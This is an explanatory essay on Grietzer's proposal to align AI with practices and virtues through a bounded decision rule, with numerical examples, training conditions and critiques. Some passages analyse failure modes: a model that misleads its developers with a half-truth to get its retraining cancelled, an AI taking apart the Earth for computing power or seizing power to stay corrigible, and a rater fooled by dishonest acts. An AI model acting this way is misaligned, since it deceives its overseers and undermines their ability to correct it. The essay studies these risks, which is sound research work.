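Mathematicians seem to care both about doing mathematics well and about what their work leads to. If they cared only about doing it properly, mathematics would be a kind of ritual, but they want to advance the subject. Yet what their work leads to is mostly more mathematics, so if each piece mattered only for what it led to, it would be hard to say where the good in mathematics was.

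The main example comes from Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians admire elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems, among other qualities, and a piece of work can have some of these without the others. But Tao observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. The best work builds on earlier achievements and makes later ones possible. Tao tentatively conjectures that there is a single underlying quality, and that the qualities mathematicians admire are different routes to it or different stages of it.

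Grietzer turns this into a condition on practices. Of the mathematical work a mathematician could do, the best must also be roughly the best way to produce more good mathematics in future. Counting blades of grass probably fails this condition, because counting one lawn well does little to help with counting the next.

This isn't meant as a definition of good mathematics. A healthy tiger and a healthy human both tend to be healthy five minutes later, because their bodies repair themselves and they avoid danger, but we can still tell them apart.

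The condition also explains Grietzer's unusual view that usefulness can support a claim to intrinsic value. People who defend quantum physics often mention the technology it has made possible, without meaning that the physics is worth only as much as the technology. A consequentialist might suspect that they value the physics for its usefulness and have mistaken this for intrinsic value. Grietzer thinks the usefulness is evidence that the physics belongs to a larger activity whose parts help one another flourish. This gives us a reason to take the practice seriously, but the consequentialist's simpler explanation fits the same facts.

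A more practical argument is that practices filter out mistakes. If a mathematician with a bad idea of where the field should go writes papers that are no good, other mathematicians will probably ignore them, but one who bribes editors or fakes results, as Bright's truth seekers might, avoids this check. So even someone who cared only about the future of mathematics would often do better to rely on good work than on a private theory of what the field needs.

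Grietzer adds that the total may mean little outside the practice. Suppose a planner ranks Aristotle's work as the greatest achievement in philosophy. The planner would then have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, and whether later copies should count for less because they repeat the first. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher trying to write a good book never has to answer them, and at most needs to compare how different books might affect philosophy as it exists.

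### A limit on what the future can buy

Grietzer treats kindness and honesty as practices, like mathematics, even though they apply to everything an agent does while mathematics has its own subject matter. For these two, Grietzer proposes a decision rule in which the agent adds a bounded score for the act itself to a more tightly bounded score for the acts it expects to perform later.

Here is one version, with invented numbers. Let *x* be the honesty of the act, from 0 to 1, and let *X* be the total honesty the agent expects from its later acts. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

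10*x* + 3(1 − e^(−*X*/10)).

The first term can't exceed 10. The second gets closer to 3 as *X* grows but never goes above it.

| Option | *x* | *X* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.9 | 10 | 10.90 |
| Tell a lie that secures much more honesty later | 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.00 |
| Make a slight compromise | 0.85 | 30 | 11.35 |

An agent that maximized *X* would choose the lie, but an agent following this rule rejects it by a wide margin and would still do so if *X* were a billion. The agent following this rule also cares about the future, so it prefers the slight compromise to the plain truth.

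The future can never add more than 3 points, so the agent will never give up more than 0.3 of *x* for it. In the table, telling the truth already earns 1.90 of the 3 points. That leaves only 1.10 to gain, so the agent would give up much less than 0.3 and would not accept an honesty level below about 0.79.

The rule lets the agent act worse now when it would otherwise act less well later. Suppose the company's retraining would leave the model with no honesty, so that reporting the results has an *X* of 0 and scores 9.00. A misleading half-truth that gets the retraining cancelled has an *x* of 0.65 and an *X* of 1,000, and scores 9.50. The model still wouldn't tell the outright lie, but it would mislead its developers when they particularly need the truth.

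A designer could lower the second limit from 3 to 1. In the original example, telling the truth would then score 9.63 and the slight compromise 9.45, and the agent would never give up more than 0.1 of *x* for the sake of the future. With the limit at 0, the agent would honour honesty at each moment and ignore the future.

Small compromises can also add up. Because the agent scores each act separately, it might divide a lie into ten slightly misleading remarks and find each one acceptable. The commenters on Byrnes's proposal had a similar worry about plans that each take away a little human control.

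According to Grietzer, the conflict between present and future honesty should rarely be severe. Suppose the model can also report the results and openly argue against the retraining, with an *x* of 0.9 and an *X* of 200. This option scores 12.00, more than any other so far. Honesty qualifies as a practice only if there is nearly always a very honest act available that is also a good way to promote honesty. That is plausible among people who reward honesty with trust, but less plausible for an agent whose overseers would ignore its objections.

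### Buses, amphetamines and the planet

An AI devoted to promoting mathematics mathematically would have no interest in bribing editors, but it might still be unsafe, depending on what counts as doing mathematics. Mathematicians do many things that aren't quite mathematics, and Grietzer asks which of them count. He asks this about a mathematician picking up a pen, taking the bus to her office or buying amphetamines, and about an AI opening a programming console or taking over the Earth to use as computing material.

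If an agent could count anything that helps mathematics as part of mathematics, it would again be promoting mathematics by any means. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries but admits they are hard to draw, and suggests pairing each practice with *support practices*, which have their own standards. For example, a good couples' therapist helps a relationship without becoming part of it. Fundraising, coaching and building offices could likewise each have a proper way of helping mathematics.

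This limits how the helper may affect the practice it supports, but not how it may affect everyone else. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that looks after a couple's marriage very well, and takes the Earth apart for computing power to do it even better. To prevent this, Grietzer turns to virtues that apply everywhere. The therapist should do its work kindly, respectfully and honestly, and kindness rules out taking the Earth apart.

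The virtues have to prevent the worst outcomes, and the boundaries of mathematics can't do it alone. Critics of aligning AI with virtues complain that virtues leave too much undefined, such as whom the agent should be kind to and what it owes a duty to. An agent that answered these questions strangely could do something terrible and still give itself a high score for kindness.

Grietzer also discusses a case in which doing the best mathematics isn't what most benefits mathematics. A billionaire promises to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the distinguished mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would be worthless as mathematics, but it would do more for the subject than any theorem. Grietzer accepts the counterexample and claims only that doing the best mathematics and doing what is best for the subject roughly coincide in ordinary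 circumstances.

Lurie should obviously do the long division. But if we applied the rule for honesty to mathematics, with *x* at 0.01 and *X* at 1,000, the long division would score only 3.10, and he would refuse and go back to his theorem. Grietzer's rule is for virtues, and this case suggests it shouldn't be extended to everything an agent values. Unlike a lie, which wrongs the person who hears it, an afternoon spent on worthless mathematics wrongs nobody. We could treat the long division as fundraising, but then an agent would have to recognize which other departures from mathematics were equally innocent.

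The approach looks most useful for properties like corrigibility. An AI that wanted to maximize its own corrigibility over its lifetime would have a reason to seize power, because somebody might otherwise make it less corrigible. A fixed rule against disobeying direct orders is too weak, because an AI could follow it without caring whether people can still give it orders tomorrow. On Grietzer's view, a corrigible AI would try to stay corrigible, but only by means that leave people able to correct it.

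### Training an agent to do this

Grietzer suggests rewarding a language model for how well each act exercises some quality *x*, with a limit on the total reward. A second model would probably do the rating. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The quality must be natural enough to generalize. Rewarding some honest acts must make the model more likely to be honest in situations it hasn't seen.
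2. Good acts must build up what the agent needs for more good acts. Someone who wants to be a great actor could become president first and use the fame to get parts. The approach needs a route more like starting in a regional theatre, where acting well leads to better directors and better roles.
3. The agent must be able to gain every ability it needs without becoming worse in the relevant way. The most effective engineering manager might be ruthless, but a nice one can keep getting more effective and stay nice.
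4. The trained model must help to build a better rater, as judged by human experts, and it must be possible to repeat this.

The second condition is meant to make seizing power unnecessary. If honest work brings an agent enough trust and resources for more honest work, the agent loses little by not seeking power elsewhere. The third condition is less likely to hold for every ability. A model that learns to negotiate or to defend against hackers may at some point gain more from deception than from another honest technique.

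The fourth depends heavily on the experts. When He and colleagues trained models on the models' own majority answers, the models became confident and wrong. A rater built from the model it rates could similarly reinforce that model's mistakes. The rating is also still a proxy, so a dishonest act can look honest. The limit on total reward doesn't prevent this, but it reduces what the agent can gain by fooling the rater many times.

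Grietzer expects such an agent, once it exists, to be unusually stable. Suppose a government sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases its budget whenever it reports catching an enemy. The police then have a reason to find more enemies, and may end up controlling the government. Parts of an AI that serve a goal could grow more powerful and distort that goal in the same way. If every part instead has to act democratically, or honestly, its success strengthens the behaviour the whole agent is supposed to have. This argument assumes that training can apply the standard to every part, including parts nobody knows how to identify.

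Critics doubt that any of this comes naturally to a machine. Human practices come from how people live together, and an AI might have quite different ones. If optimizing is what machines naturally do well, then "promote *x* *x*-ingly" becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which gives a designer no guidance. If machines have some other excellence, someone needs to explain what it is and why it would resemble human virtue.

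Other critics doubt that a virtue can cause an agent to act. An agent can use its knowledge by predicting what each act would lead to and choosing the one with the best result. No equally general method starts from a virtue, so honesty may describe how some agents behave without causing them to act that way. Grietzer's rule avoids part of this objection because the agent still predicts and compares. But the agent also needs a way to rate the honesty of an act it has never seen before, and the rule doesn't provide one.

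Experiments could settle some of this, but Grietzer reports none. The closest evidence comes from MONA, whose agents didn't set up rewards for their later selves. But those agents weren't trained to value a virtue or to give the future a small, limited weight.

A direct test would train three copies of one model using the same honesty ratings. Researchers would reward one copy for the honesty of each act, another for its total honesty over a long task, and the third according to Grietzer's rule. They would then give each copy a chance to tell a lie that would protect its later honesty, in a kind of situation that never came up in training. If the copy trained on the total has learned to want honesty at all, it should be the most likely to lie. But it might have learned to want high ratings instead, and then its choice would depend on whether it expected the rater to notice.
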